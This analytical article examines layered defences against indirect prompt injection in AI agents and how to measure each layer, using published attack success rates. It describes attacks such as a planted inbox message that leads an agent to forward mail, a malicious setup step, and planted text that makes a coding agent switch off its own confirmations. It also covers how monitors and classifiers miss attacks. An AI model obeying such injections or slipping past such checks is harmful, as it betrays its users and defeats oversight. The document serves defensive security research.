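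The agent's model then has the request, the messages and any warning, which is more information than any detector has. It can write the summary or call the send tool. If its training works, it doesn't call the send tool for the attacker, and the attack fails at this step.

If the model does call the send tool, the software first applies any fixed rules. A company might have disabled sending for this job, or restricted it to the company's own addresses. These rules depend only on the tool's name or the recipient's address, so nothing in the planted message can change the result.

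If no rule decides whether to allow the call, the action classifier receives the user's request and the proposed call, including the recipient and the text to be sent, but not the ten messages. A request for a summary doesn't authorise forwarding, so the classifier should block the call and return a reason. The agent will usually then go back to writing the summary. If the classifier wrongly allows the call, the confirmation shows the user a message they never asked for. The user can judge what they wanted better than any model can, but may approve the call without reading it carefully.

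If the user asks the agent to answer the vendor's questions, the company can no longer disable sending, and the recipient may be legitimate. The classifier then has to determine whether the contents go beyond what the user wanted, even though its input doesn't include the questions. More of the protection therefore depends on the input probe and the model's training.

If a subagent reads the mail and reports back, a planted instruction could also reach the main agent inside what looks like an ordinary summary. Claude Code can attach a warning to a suspicious report but doesn't withhold it. If the classifier is unavailable for the final review, the report arrives with a note to verify the work. The classifier still checks what the main agent does next, and it also reviews messages between agents before Claude Code delivers them.

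### A warning depends on the model that reads it

An input probe that only warns can't stop an attack by itself. It gives the agent's model a reason to be careful, and the model may or may not act on it. The attack success rate before the action classifier has two parts:

success rate = (share missed × share obeyed without a warning) + (share caught × share obeyed despite a warning)

In a hypothetical case, the probe catches 900 of 1,000 planted messages, and the software passes them to the agent with a warning. The agent still obeys 18 of them, along with eight of the 100 that the probe missed, so 26 attacks succeed. If the software had withheld every flagged message, only eight would have succeeded.

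The probe and the trained refusal are therefore designed to work together. A new model can change how much protection the probe provides even if the probe stays the same, so a developer has to test the two together whenever the model changes. An injection persuasive enough to turn the model against its user may also persuade it to ignore the warning.

The evidence on warnings is mixed. Dong and colleagues used an activation probe to trigger warnings, which stopped every attack on one model in difficult settings. But a smaller model often failed to respond safely even when it had identified the risk in its reasoning.

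Developers may accept this dependence because warnings limit the harm from false alarms. A needless warning leaves a harmless email intact, whereas blocking the email could make the summary incomplete. This difference matters for a probe that scans every tool result. Anthropic's engineering post on auto mode gives neither a miss rate nor a false alarm rate for its probe, so outsiders can't check whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

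Claude Code's action classifier depends less on the agent's judgement, because it can block an action even if the agent is convinced that the action is right. Anthropic argues that getting past both detectors is significantly harder for an attacker than getting past either one alone.

### The published stacks compared

The table covers products from four companies. The last column lists details missing from the companies' own descriptions of these defences.

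| Product | Check on what the agent reads | Check on what it is about to do | When the user decides | Fixed limits | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Input probe adds a warning | Action classifier blocks and gives a reason | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | Rules set by the user or company; sandbox | The probe's design and threshold |
| Gemini in Chrome | Page classifier prevents actions based on flagged content | Critic rejects the action and the model replans | After repeated rejections; before sensitive sites, sign-ins, purchases and messages | Limits on sites; the model has no direct access to stored passwords | Thresholds; number of rejections before a hand-over |
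| Codex, Auto-review | No separate probe described | Action classifier denies and gives a rationale | When the agent asks, or after 3 denials in a row or 10 in 50 reviews | Sandbox; network rules | Whether an input probe runs as well |
| ChatGPT Atlas | Monitoring of an unspecified kind | Monitoring of an unspecified kind | Before purchases, emails and similar actions | Logged-out mode, if the user chooses it | What the monitors inspect; thresholds |
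| Copilot in Edge, 2025 preview | Prompt Shields | A second model looks for drift from the task | When a site seems unrelated or sensitive | Approved sites; no saved passwords or downloads | Thresholds; response to a Prompt Shields detection |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Injection classifiers | User approval | Before content leaves, as in an email | The user's own permissions; fewer outbound routes | Thresholds |

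The two coding agents normally involve the user only after a detector flags a problem or the agent itself asks. The browsers and office products also ask before certain kinds of action. This is probably because a coding agent may run hundreds of commands in an hour, while an assistant sends far fewer emails, so its user can reasonably check each one.

Chrome's stack combines the most kinds of defence. For each task, a separate component that doesn't read web content decides which sites are relevant. In the full design, the agent can read from one set of sites but click or type only on a smaller set, so even a hijacked agent could pass data only to that smaller set. Chrome also hides embedded content, such as adverts, that comes from unrelated sites. When Parker described the design in December 2025, Google had shipped a simpler version that tracked only the sites where the agent could both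 read and act.

Some of Chrome's confirmations are more reliable than others. Chrome uses a fixed list to decide when to ask the user for approval before the agent opens a banking or medical site, and it also asks before the agent signs in through Google's password manager. Before purchases and messages, the agent "will try to pause", which depends on a model recognising that it is about to take one of these actions. The inbox attack falls under this less reliable kind of confirmation.

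Microsoft's defences differ by product. Microsoft's *Considerations for Safe Agentic Browsing* (2025) describes the Edge preview, where a user could require approval for every site. Two more defences, Spotlighting and TaskTracker, were still being tested. TaskTracker checks the model's activations for drift from the task. Microsoft 365 Copilot ignores planted instructions once it detects them, according to Nakibly (2025), a Microsoft employee. In Copilot Studio, where companies build their own agents, Microsoft's Defender security software allows or blocks each tool call before it runs (Microsoft, 2026), which is closer to Claude Code's action check.

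### The case for fixed limits

Nearly all the detectors in these stacks are models that can make mistakes. Microsoft calls such defences probabilistic because they make an attack less likely to succeed but don't rule it out. It contrasts them with deterministic defences, which can guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model outputs. Security engineers traditionally prefer guarantees, since an attacker can keep trying until a probabilistic defence fails.

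OpenAI concedes part of this argument, reporting that its testers found cases where they could mislead Auto-review into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues do not expect this kind of system to ever provide deterministic guarantees, and write that it "sacrifices determinism for expressivity".

In August 2026, Willison described an attack that he thought no version of auto mode could stop. A project's instructions for running its tests include an ordinary-looking setup step, which runs a malicious package that steals data. The step looks like part of the user's task, which gives an action classifier little basis for blocking it. He concluded that he should find a way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

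Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, but the potential damage grows as companies give agents more access. A fixed limit can cap the damage even when every model's judgement is wrong.

The simplest fixed limits block a route by which data can leave. After a security researcher showed that Copilot could leak data through an image URL, Microsoft blocked that route and similar ones, such as certain untrusted links. OpenAI (2026) allows its own staff's Codex agents to reach listed internet destinations, blocks those on a second list, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. It also keeps Codex's login credentials in the operating system's secure store.

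Information-flow control is more ambitious. It tracks where data came from and limits where it can go. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) introduces an experimental version called FIDES for developers who build agents with the company's software. Each piece of content carries two labels. One marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the other records how confidential it is. The software combines the labels of everything the agent has read:

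context is untrusted if any item in it is untrusted

context confidentiality = the highest confidentiality of any item in it

Each tool has its own limits, and a call runs only if both conditions hold:

(the context is trusted, or the tool accepts untrusted content) and (context confidentiality ≤ the tool's maximum)

A developer would label the messages in the inbox untrusted and private. If the send tool accepts only public content, the software blocks the forwarding call even if the model follows the planted message and no detector recognises the attack.

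The same rule would refuse a reply the user asked for, because the agent has read the same private mail. FIDES can ask for approval instead of refusing, but this brings back the weaknesses of relying on people to approve actions. In the stricter default setting, the main model never reads untrusted text. It works from summaries written by a second model that has no tools. This requires an extra model call and may lose detail that the agent needs.

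FIDES also depends on careful upkeep. If the developer forgets to label a tool, the software treats it as trusted and public, so a single omission can open a gap without anyone noticing. Once an agent has read untrusted text, the software treats the rest of its run as untrusted unless the developer removes that text from the context.

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, requires more extensive changes. To add it to an existing agent, a company has to rebuild the software that runs the agent's tools. Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* that the agent writes structured plans instead of making ordinary tool calls. A special interpreter runs each plan, tracks where every piece of data came from and checks a policy before each call. Chrome's critic draws partly on CaMeL and is also isolated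 from web content, but it lacks CaMeL's guarantee because the critic is itself a model.

### Why developers use both

Strict limits also obstruct legitimate work. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but hard to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability, and a task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Users often respond by removing the protection. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to let some shell commands run without approval, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI staff allowed every command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything. Both companies were promoting automatic review when they published these findings, but users' removal of protections is still a real drawback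 of strict limits.

A fixed limit also guarantees protection only against the actions it covers. A list of approved sites doesn't stop an agent from posting private data on one of them. Microsoft points out that an agent can leak information by calling or not calling a tool, if the attacker can observe the effect. A limit that the agent can change offers little protection. Kashyap and colleagues cite a 2025 vulnerability in GitHub Copilot, where planted text could make the coding agent switch off its own confirmation requests and then run the attacker's command.

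Kashyap and colleagues put the check in the core of the operating system, out of the agent's reach. Their defence, Argus, stops only the offending process, returns feedback so that the agent can replan, and ends the session if the agent uses up its retries. It can be added to an agent without changing the agent's code. But fixed checks can't settle every case, so Argus also has to interpret whether an operation fits the user's request, and it can get this wrong even though it is very hard to tamper with. It blocked 74.1% of attacks on average in the researchers' own benchmark.

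Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* recommends combining both kinds of defence, while acknowledging that this adds delay, false alarms and maintenance. The published stacks mostly follow this approach. Fixed limits seem best suited to credentials and outbound routes, where a developer can state the rule in advance. For example, withholding a password from an agent prevents the agent from revealing it. Detectors are more useful when judging an action depends on knowing what the user wanted, such as when an agent is allowed to send email but has chosen the wrong contents.

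OpenAI's Codex combines a sandbox with a reviewer called Auto-review. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. If too many routine actions reach Auto-review, OpenAI advises companies to add narrow exceptions to the sandbox boundary, such as one extra folder or one specific test command, before they consider making the reviewer more lenient.

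## Measuring what each layer adds

When an attack on a layered product fails, the result doesn't show which layer stopped it. The model might have ignored the planted instruction on its own, or a probe might have caught an instruction the model would have obeyed. To find out, a tester runs the same attacks with one layer off and then on, keeps everything else the same, and compares the attack success rates. Anthropic's recent system cards contain detailed comparisons of this kind for agents that write code, operate a graphical interface or browse the web.

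### From two rates to a conditional miss rate

In the invented inbox test, the agent obeyed eight of 100 planted messages and the detector missed ten of 100. Suppose the tester repeats the test, this time withholding every message the detector flags, and two attacks succeed. The attack success rate has fallen from 8% to 2%, and there are several ways to express the change:

absolute reduction = rate off − rate on = 6 percentage points

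relative reduction = (rate off − rate on) / rate off = 75%

conditional miss rate = rate on / rate off = 25%

A layer's conditional miss rate is the share it misses of the attacks that would have got past every other layer. The detector missed 10% of the 100 planted messages, but it missed two of the eight that the agent would have obeyed, or 25%. The 25% figure is more useful to a company that already has the agent and is considering adding the detector, because the agent would have ignored the other 92 messages anyway.

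The ratio of attack success rates with and without a layer is only an estimate of the layer's effect. An agent can obey a planted message in one run and ignore it in the next, so some attacks may succeed with the layer on that failed with it off. When a probe only adds a warning, as Claude Code's does, the ratio reflects both the probe's detection and the model's response to the warning.

Researchers can't switch off a model's trained refusals to measure what they add. If the model is open-weight, they can test it before and after the training, as Chen and colleagues did with Llama. With commercial models, outsiders can usually only compare one release with the next, and the two will differ in many ways besides their resistance to injection.

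Measuring what each of two detectors adds takes four test runs: one with neither detector, one with each alone, and one with both. Developers often publish only the first and last, which show what the pair achieves but not how much each detector contributes.

### Coding agents and a stronger attacker

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, reports coding tests with Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against newer ones. Shade makes 200 attempts in each scenario, or 8,000 in all. For this card, Gray Swan built a stronger version by training it longer on more varied attacks, and Anthropic plans to use that version as its main coding test.

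The table shows the stronger attacker's results against models with extended reasoning turned on. The conditional miss rate is the second success rate divided by the first.

| Model | Attack success rate per attempt, probe off → on | Conditional miss rate | Scenarios with a success, out of 40, probe off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 56.87% → 12.80% | 23% | 38 → 36 |
| Fable 5 | 86.87% → 34.09% | 39% | 40 → 39 |
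| Opus 5 | 90.93% → 18.21% | 20% | 40 → 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.47% → 15.76% | 81% | 36 → 35 |

The probe stopped more than three quarters of the individual attempts that would have succeeded against Fable 5.1. But it only reduced the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded within 200 attempts from 38 to 36.

The probe's value also depends on the model. It cut Opus 5's attack success rate by 73 percentage points but Sonnet 5's by less than four. Sonnet 5 was easily the most resistant of the four models without the probe, but Fable 5.1 had a slightly lower attack success rate with the probe on, because most of the attacks that beat Sonnet 5 also got past the probe. A company that chose its model from the results without detectors and then turned on the probe would have ended up with the second-best combination.

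Anthropic considers this test highly permissive and doesn't offer its results as a forecast. Shade trained on the same scenarios used for scoring, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the details of the target and risks detection with every attempt. The comparison between off and on is still informative because both runs faced the same attacker. But the card lists only earlier Claude models as Shade's training targets, and an attacker that had also trained against the probe would presumably get past it more often.

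Opus 5.5 came out three weeks later. According to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), it matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test reported. But it refused malicious requests from users at the lowest rate of the models compared, another sign that the two kinds of refusal can vary independently.

### When another safeguard swaps the model

Most of the coding results for Fable 5.1 come from an older model, Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 has a classifier that looks for cybersecurity misuse, and when the classifier flags a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. The September card was the first to include fallbacks in all these tests, so that the figures would match what users experience.

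Against the original version of Shade, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 9.26% of the time without the probe and 2.05% with it. In the run without the probe, Opus 4.8 produced 95% of the valid responses. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Against the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests fell back to Opus 4.8, and no attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The overall attack success rate was 56.87%, which suggests that attacks succeeded on roughly 89% of the requests that fell back.

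So a safeguard against misuse by the user made the product easier for a third party to hijack. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

No successes in 2,826 requests is encouraging, but the result doesn't isolate the effect of Fable 5.1's trained refusal. The misuse classifier determined which requests Fable 5.1 answered, and it probably diverted those that looked most like hacking, which may have included the most effective attacks. Measuring the trained refusal alone would require running all 8,000 attempts with fallback disabled. Outside testers can't do this because Anthropic now requires them to keep its blocking classifiers on.

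The results for Opus 5 show how much fallbacks can change a figure. In the July card, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 0.56% for the original Shade attacker, with extended reasoning on and no probe. In September, the rate was 2.68%, and the number of scenarios with at least one success had risen from 13 to 27. Opus 4.8 had answered 57% of the requests as a fallback. Sonnet 5 had no fallbacks, and its rate went from 0.31% to 0.3%. The probe's conditional miss rate for Opus 5 fell from 32% to 15% between the two cards. Anyone who didn't know that the model behind the probe had changed would think the probe had improved.

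Fallbacks did no measurable harm on another test, Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which contains 1,804 attacks from public contests in 37 scenarios. Attacks succeeded in 0.06% of the runs that the fallback model served and 0.07% of those that Fable 5.1 served directly. The results may differ from Shade's because Shade had trained against earlier Claude models, possibly including Opus 4.8, while Gray Swan chose attacks that worked on many different models.

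This benchmark also shows why comparisons between companies are a poor measure of individual layers. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their injection-specific safeguards, but it reached other companies' models through public services that may have safeguards of their own. Within 15 attempts, an attacker had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer. Any hidden safeguards would have helped Gemini, so detectors are unlikely to explain the gap. But the gap can't be attributed to training alone, because Fable 5.1 still had its misuse classifiers and fallbacks.

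### The July results for coding

The July card is easier to interpret because its tests did not include fallbacks. These results are for the original Shade attacker, again with extended reasoning on.

| Model | Attack success rate per attempt, probe off → on | Conditional miss rate | Scenarios with a success, out of 40, probe off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.56% → 0.18% | 32% | 13 → 4 |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% → 2.09% | 30% | 23 → 15 |
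| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% → 0.09% | 29% | 7 → 5 |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% → 0.41% | 91% | 8 → 11 |

With the probe on, about three in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded still succeeded against each of the first three models. This consistency is surprising because Opus 4.8 was more than 20 times as easy to hijack as Sonnet 5.

Mythos 5 is the exception, and Anthropic doesn't explain why. The rates correspond to about 36 successes without the probe and 33 with it, out of 8,000 attempts. With so few successes, a couple of unusual scenarios could change the ratio a lot. The rise from eight to 11 scenarios is probably chance too, since a probe that flags suspicious text has no obvious way to help an attack succeed. The probe's small effect could also be real, if it couldn't detect the few attacks that beat Mythos 5.

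The table can also be used to divide the credit between the model and the probe. Suppose a company starts with Opus 4.8 and no probe, at 7.03%, and ends with Opus 5 and the probe, at 0.18%. The total improvement is 6.85 percentage points. How much of it belongs to the probe depends on the order of the changes:

| Order | Removed by the new model | Removed by the probe |
|---|---|---|
| New model first | 6.47 points | 0.38 points |
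| Probe first | 1.91 points | 4.94 points |

Both rows are correct. The probe lowers the attack success rate by nearly five percentage points in one row, but by less than half a point in the other, where it is added to an up-to-date agent. The layer added first shows a larger reduction because it has more successful attacks to stop.

Ratios are less sensitive to the order here. The share of successful attacks that remains is the product of the shares that each change leaves:

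0.18 / 7.03 = (0.56 / 7.03) × (0.18 / 0.56) ≈ 8% × 32% ≈ 2.6%

If the company adds the probe first, the shares are about 30% for the probe and 9% for the new model. In either order, moving from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 made more difference than adding the probe. Training against injections may not account for all of that gain, because a new release changes many things. The ratios stay stable only when the probe works about equally well on both models. It did for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but would not have for Mythos 5.

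The July card also included results for models with extended reasoning off. For Opus 4.8, the attack success rate was 17.44% without the probe and 4.11% with it. Turning off reasoning more than doubled this model's vulnerability, and the probe offset much of the increase.

The equivalent rows for the newer Claude 5 models were wrong. Gray Swan later found that these models had been reasoning during the runs because the default setting in Anthropic's API had changed. In the September card, which used the correct setting and included fallbacks, Opus 5 without reasoning fell from 3.61% to 0.42% with the probe on.

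### Graphical interfaces

The probe made less difference when the agent operated a computer through its graphical interface. Anthropic again used Shade, with 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, or 2,800 in total. The results below are for models with extended reasoning on, and the numbers of successes are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model and card | Attack success rate per attempt, probe off → on | Successes, probe off → on | Conditional miss rate |
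|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, September | 0.07% → 0.07% | 2 → 2 | 100% |
| Fable 5, September | 2.50% → 1.93% | 70 → 54 | 77% |
| Opus 5, September | 0.18% → 0.18% | 5 → 5 | 100% |
| Opus 5, July | 0.54% → 0.25% | 15 → 7 | 46% |
| Opus 4.8, July | 7.14% → 5.11% | 200 → 143 | 72% |
| Mythos 5, July | 0.82% → 0.46% | 23 → 13 | 56% |
| Sonnet 5, both | 2.25% → 1.46% | 63 → 41 | 65% |

The two conditional miss rates of 100% are based on only two attacks in one case and five in the other, too few to show whether the probe is useless for these models or just had little to catch. The evidence is firmest for Opus 4.8, where 200 attacks beat the model and the probe missed 72% of them. In coding, the probe missed only 30% of the attacks that beat the same model.

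Neither card explains the difference. An agent that works through a graphical interface gets much of its information from screenshots, and a planted instruction may be harder for a probe to detect in a screenshot than in a coding tool's text output. Whatever the cause, a company can't assume that a probe tested on coding agents will protect agents that use graphical interfaces equally well.

In the July card, the attack success rate for Opus 5 with reasoning labelled as off rose from 0.39% to 0.43% when testers switched the probe on. That was one extra success in 2,800 attempts, and Anthropic rightly treated it as noise. This was also one of the rows Gray Swan had mislabelled. With reasoning actually off, the September figures were 3.57% without the probe and 3.29% with it, or about 100 successes and 92.

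The corrected figures show that many attacks on Opus 5 without reasoning succeeded and that the probe stopped few of them. The July row had suggested that the model was so resistant that the probe had almost nothing left to stop. The probe did much better with Sonnet 5 without reasoning, where it cut the corrected attack success rate from 4.86% to 1.04%.

VentureBeat reports that in this setting, attackers given 200 attempts against an earlier model, Opus 4.6, succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, and Anthropic's later tests used 14. If the earlier test did too, the safeguards blocked every attempt in three more scenarios.

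### Browser agents and the missing runs

For browser agents, Anthropic compares the model alone with auto mode, which combines the input probe and the action classifier. The tests ran in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. The July test had 129 simulated environments and the September test had 110, with ten attempts per environment. A program in each environment checked whether the injection had worked.

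| Model | Card | Without safeguards | With auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | September | 2.64% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | September | 6.04% | 0.09% |
| Opus 5 | September | 2.09% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | September | 0.28% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | July | 3.70% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | July | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Mythos 5 | July | 29.7% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | July | 0.93% | 0% |

A result of zero successful attacks is stronger evidence when there were more attacks to stop. Auto mode stopped every attack that would otherwise have succeeded in two tests, but there were only about three in the September test of Sonnet 5, compared with about 383 in the July test of Mythos 5. With Opus 4.8, it cut successful attacks from about 406 to one, a conditional miss rate of roughly 0.25%. The Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 results are the strongest for detectors in either card.

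The results also combine the effects of two detectors, a probe and an action classifier. Neither card gives browser figures for either one alone, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much each contributed. For illustration, suppose the probe let through 30% of the attacks on Opus 4.8, as it did in coding. The attack success rate would have fallen from 31.5% to about 9.4%, and the classifier would have stopped nearly all the rest. If the probe let through 72%, as it did with graphical interfaces, the rate would have been about 22.7% before the classifier acted. But the probe may be far better on web pages than in either of those settings, in which case the classifier could have stopped almost no attacks.

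Cowork always runs the probe, whether or not auto mode is on. The "without safeguards" column therefore describes a setup that doesn't exist in Cowork. Customers who leave auto mode off have only the probe, and the result for that setup is unpublished, so they can't work out how much risk turning auto mode on would remove.

The choice of attacks also favours the detectors. According to Anthropic's September card, the attacks came from tests against Opus 4.7 and were then replayed against newer models. They had already worked against a model, but the card doesn't mention selecting attacks that could get past auto mode. A tester who saw auto mode's decisions and revised the attacks in response might get more through.

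Fallbacks affected the September browser test too. Opus 4.8 took over in 11% of the attempts on Fable 5.1, and those attempts produced 20 of the 29 successes without safeguards. About 17% of the attempts in which Opus 4.8 took over succeeded, compared with less than 1% of those with no fallback. The only success against auto mode in September, in the test of Fable 5, also followed a fallback to Opus 4.8. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

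### Better safeguards around the same models

An older chart, which Anthropic published in November 2025, shows the effect of changing the safeguards while keeping the models the same. It gives attack success rates for four models in Anthropic's browser test, each with no safeguards, with the old safeguards and with improved ones. Each rate is based on about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts.

| Model | Model only | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
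|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The old safeguards let through 95% of the attacks that would have succeeded against Opus 4.5 without them, while the improved ones let through 18%. Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, was safer with the improved safeguards than Opus 4.5 was without them, so at that time a company could gain more protection from better detectors than from the best available model.

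By July 2026, at least in coding, upgrading the model had come to reduce attacks more than adding the probe did. Moving from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 cut the attack success rate by 92%, while the probe cut it by about 70%. These figures come from different tests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that neither training nor detection is always the more productive area to work on.

The chart shows successful attacks as a share of those each model encountered. This is sensible, because a browser agent that never opens the hostile page has not resisted an attack. But the number of attacks counted can differ between setups, because an attempt may drop out of the calculation if a safeguard stops the task before the agent reaches the attack. In its later browser tests, Anthropic avoided this problem by selecting environments in which the agent always encounters the attack.

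### Scoring layers separately and together

Researchers rarely publish results for all four combinations of two detectors, as Meta did for LlamaFirewall. Chennabasappa and colleagues ran the AgentDojo benchmark with no detector, with the text classifier Prompt Guard 2 alone, with the auditor AlignmentCheck alone, and with both. They also measured how many ordinary tasks the agent completed in each setup.

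| Detectors | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.7% | 42.7% |

Prompt Guard 2 alone let through 43% of the attacks that would have succeeded without a detector, but it let through about 60% of the attacks that AlignmentCheck missed. Similarly, AlignmentCheck alone let through 16%, but it let through 23% of the attacks that Prompt Guard 2 missed. Each detector therefore added less to the other than expected from its separate result, which suggests that they tended to miss some of the same attacks.

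The last column lets readers weigh each detector's security benefit against the loss in task completion. Adding AlignmentCheck to Prompt Guard 2 lowers the attack success rate by 5.8 percentage points and task completion by 4.3 points. Adding Prompt Guard 2 to AlignmentCheck lowers them by only 1.2 and 0.4 points, respectively. Anthropic's injection tables have no such column, so they don't show how often the probe interferes with harmless work.

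Those LlamaFirewall results come from a fixed benchmark. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft contest of the same name, in which people could instead adapt their attacks to each defence. Contestants sent messages to a simulated email assistant and tried to make it send an email its user had not asked for, much like the attack on the inbox agent. Some levels used a single defence, such as Prompt Shields, Spotlighting, TaskTracker or a language-model judge, and others combined them. The 839 participants produced 208,095 unique submissions.

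For each submission, the contest's software recorded whether the assistant retrieved the message, whether the defence detected it, whether the assistant sent an email, and whether the email had the right recipient and contents. Researchers can use these records to distinguish an attack that a detector caught from one that the model ignored, which they can't do from an overall success rate alone. The contest was less suited to a strict comparison of layers, because participants chose where to spend their effort. A low success rate on one level could reflect a strong defence or fewer attempts by skilled people.

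A developer can combine the advantages of both approaches by having every detector log its verdict without acting on it. A single run of the attacks then shows which ones the agent obeyed and which of those each detector would have caught, so random differences between runs can't affect the comparison. This works for detectors that block, but it can't show how an agent would respond to a warning or whether it would find another route after a refusal. To measure those responses, the developer still needs a run with the detector switched on.

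OpenAI scored a model and its monitor separately in the *Operator System Card*, published in January 2025 for its first browser agent. On 31 injection scenarios, the model was susceptible 62% of the time with no mitigations, 47% with protective prompts and 23% in its final version. OpenAI tested the monitor, which watched for injections and could pause the agent, on 77 attacks. It caught 99% of them, and 90% of its alarms were correct.

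Estimating how many attacks would succeed against both the final model and the monitor requires the monitor's miss rate on the attacks that beat the model. Multiplying the model's 23% by the monitor's 1% miss rate gives about 0.2%, but that 1% covers all the attacks in the monitor's own test, which used a different set from the model's. In the inbox example, the miss rate was 10% across all attacks and 25% on those that beat the model, so using the 10% would have understated the remaining risk by more than half.

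## Whether the layers fail independently

Multiplying two layers' miss rates gives the share of attacks that get past both only if the layers fail independently, meaning that an attack that gets past one is no more likely than any other attack to get past the second. Suppose one layer misses 10% of attacks and another misses 5%. If they fail independently, together they miss 10% × 5%, or 0.5%. But if every attack that gets past the better layer also gets past the weaker one, together they miss 5%, and the weaker layer adds no protection.

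Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the same two rates to illustrate this tenfold range. Where a pair of layers falls within it depends on the correlation ρ between their misses. If p₁ and p₂ are the separate miss rates:

joint miss rate = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

| Correlation | Joint miss rate | Attacks that pass both, out of 10,000 | Share of the first layer's misses that the second also misses |
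|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 50 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 115 | 12% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 246 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 377 | 38% |
| 0.69 | 5.0% | 500 | 50% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 more than doubles the number of attacks that get through. The correlation can't rise above about 0.69 here, because layers with different miss rates can't miss exactly the same attacks.

Two layers can have correlated misses without sharing a flaw, because some attacks are harder to stop. Suppose one attack in ten is well disguised. The first layer misses 55% of these and 5% of the rest, and the second misses 41% and 1%. Their overall miss rates are then 10% and 5%, which multiply to 0.5%. But even if the layers fail independently within each group, they jointly miss about 2.3% of all attacks, nearly five times that figure.

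Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found this effect when testing seven safeguards against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden content from a model. They attacked each safeguard separately with the same 100 harmful requests. On Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight model, the correlation between pairs of safeguards was 0.49 to 0.65, excluding the strongest safeguard. But two runs of the same attack with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62. Differences in how easily an attacker could get the model to answer each request accounted for 71% of the association between safeguards.

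When the six weaker safeguards were tested one at a time, attacks succeeded 65% to 75% of the time. If the safeguards failed independently, multiplying these rates would give the success rate against all six together, about 14%. The actual rate was 57%. The estimate is too low partly because each rate already includes the model's own refusals, so multiplying counts them six times. But even the share of requests on which all six safeguards had failed separately, 47%, was below the combined rate. Attacks succeeded 3% of the time against the strongest safeguard alone and 2% against all seven together, but the full set also refused 83 of 100 harmless requests.

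These were weak safeguards on an old model, so the figures don't carry over to today's agents. The prediction errors still show that estimates of a stack's protection can be wrong when they are based on separate tests of its parts.

### Anthropic's argument for independence

Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 says that auto mode's input probe acts on incoming data and its action classifier on outgoing actions, "so that the two layers fail independently". Anthropic's engineering post explains that the classifier never receives the planted text, so that text can't persuade it directly. To succeed, an injection has to evade the probe and steer the agent into making a tool call that the classifier judges safe and in line with the user's wishes.

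This design removes one important way for both detectors to fail together. But the attacker's text still influences the agent's actions, which the classifier then judges. Anthropic acknowledges that an injection that hijacks the agent might also get past the classifier. Its argument shows that an attacker has to get past two defences, but not that the second is as likely to stop attacks that have beaten the first as it is to stop other attacks.

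Some of the confusion comes from using "independent" to mean "separable". *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) calls a model's compliance and the agent's execution independent events because one can happen without the other. In one setup, the model complied with every attack and the agent software blocked them all, which shows that the two layers are separable. Because the model never refused, there were no refusals to compare with, so this result can't show whether the layers' failures are correlated.

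A direct test would record, for each attack, whether the probe missed it and whether the classifier would have missed the resulting action. Anthropic's browser results cover only the two combined, so they can't show whether the layers fail independently.

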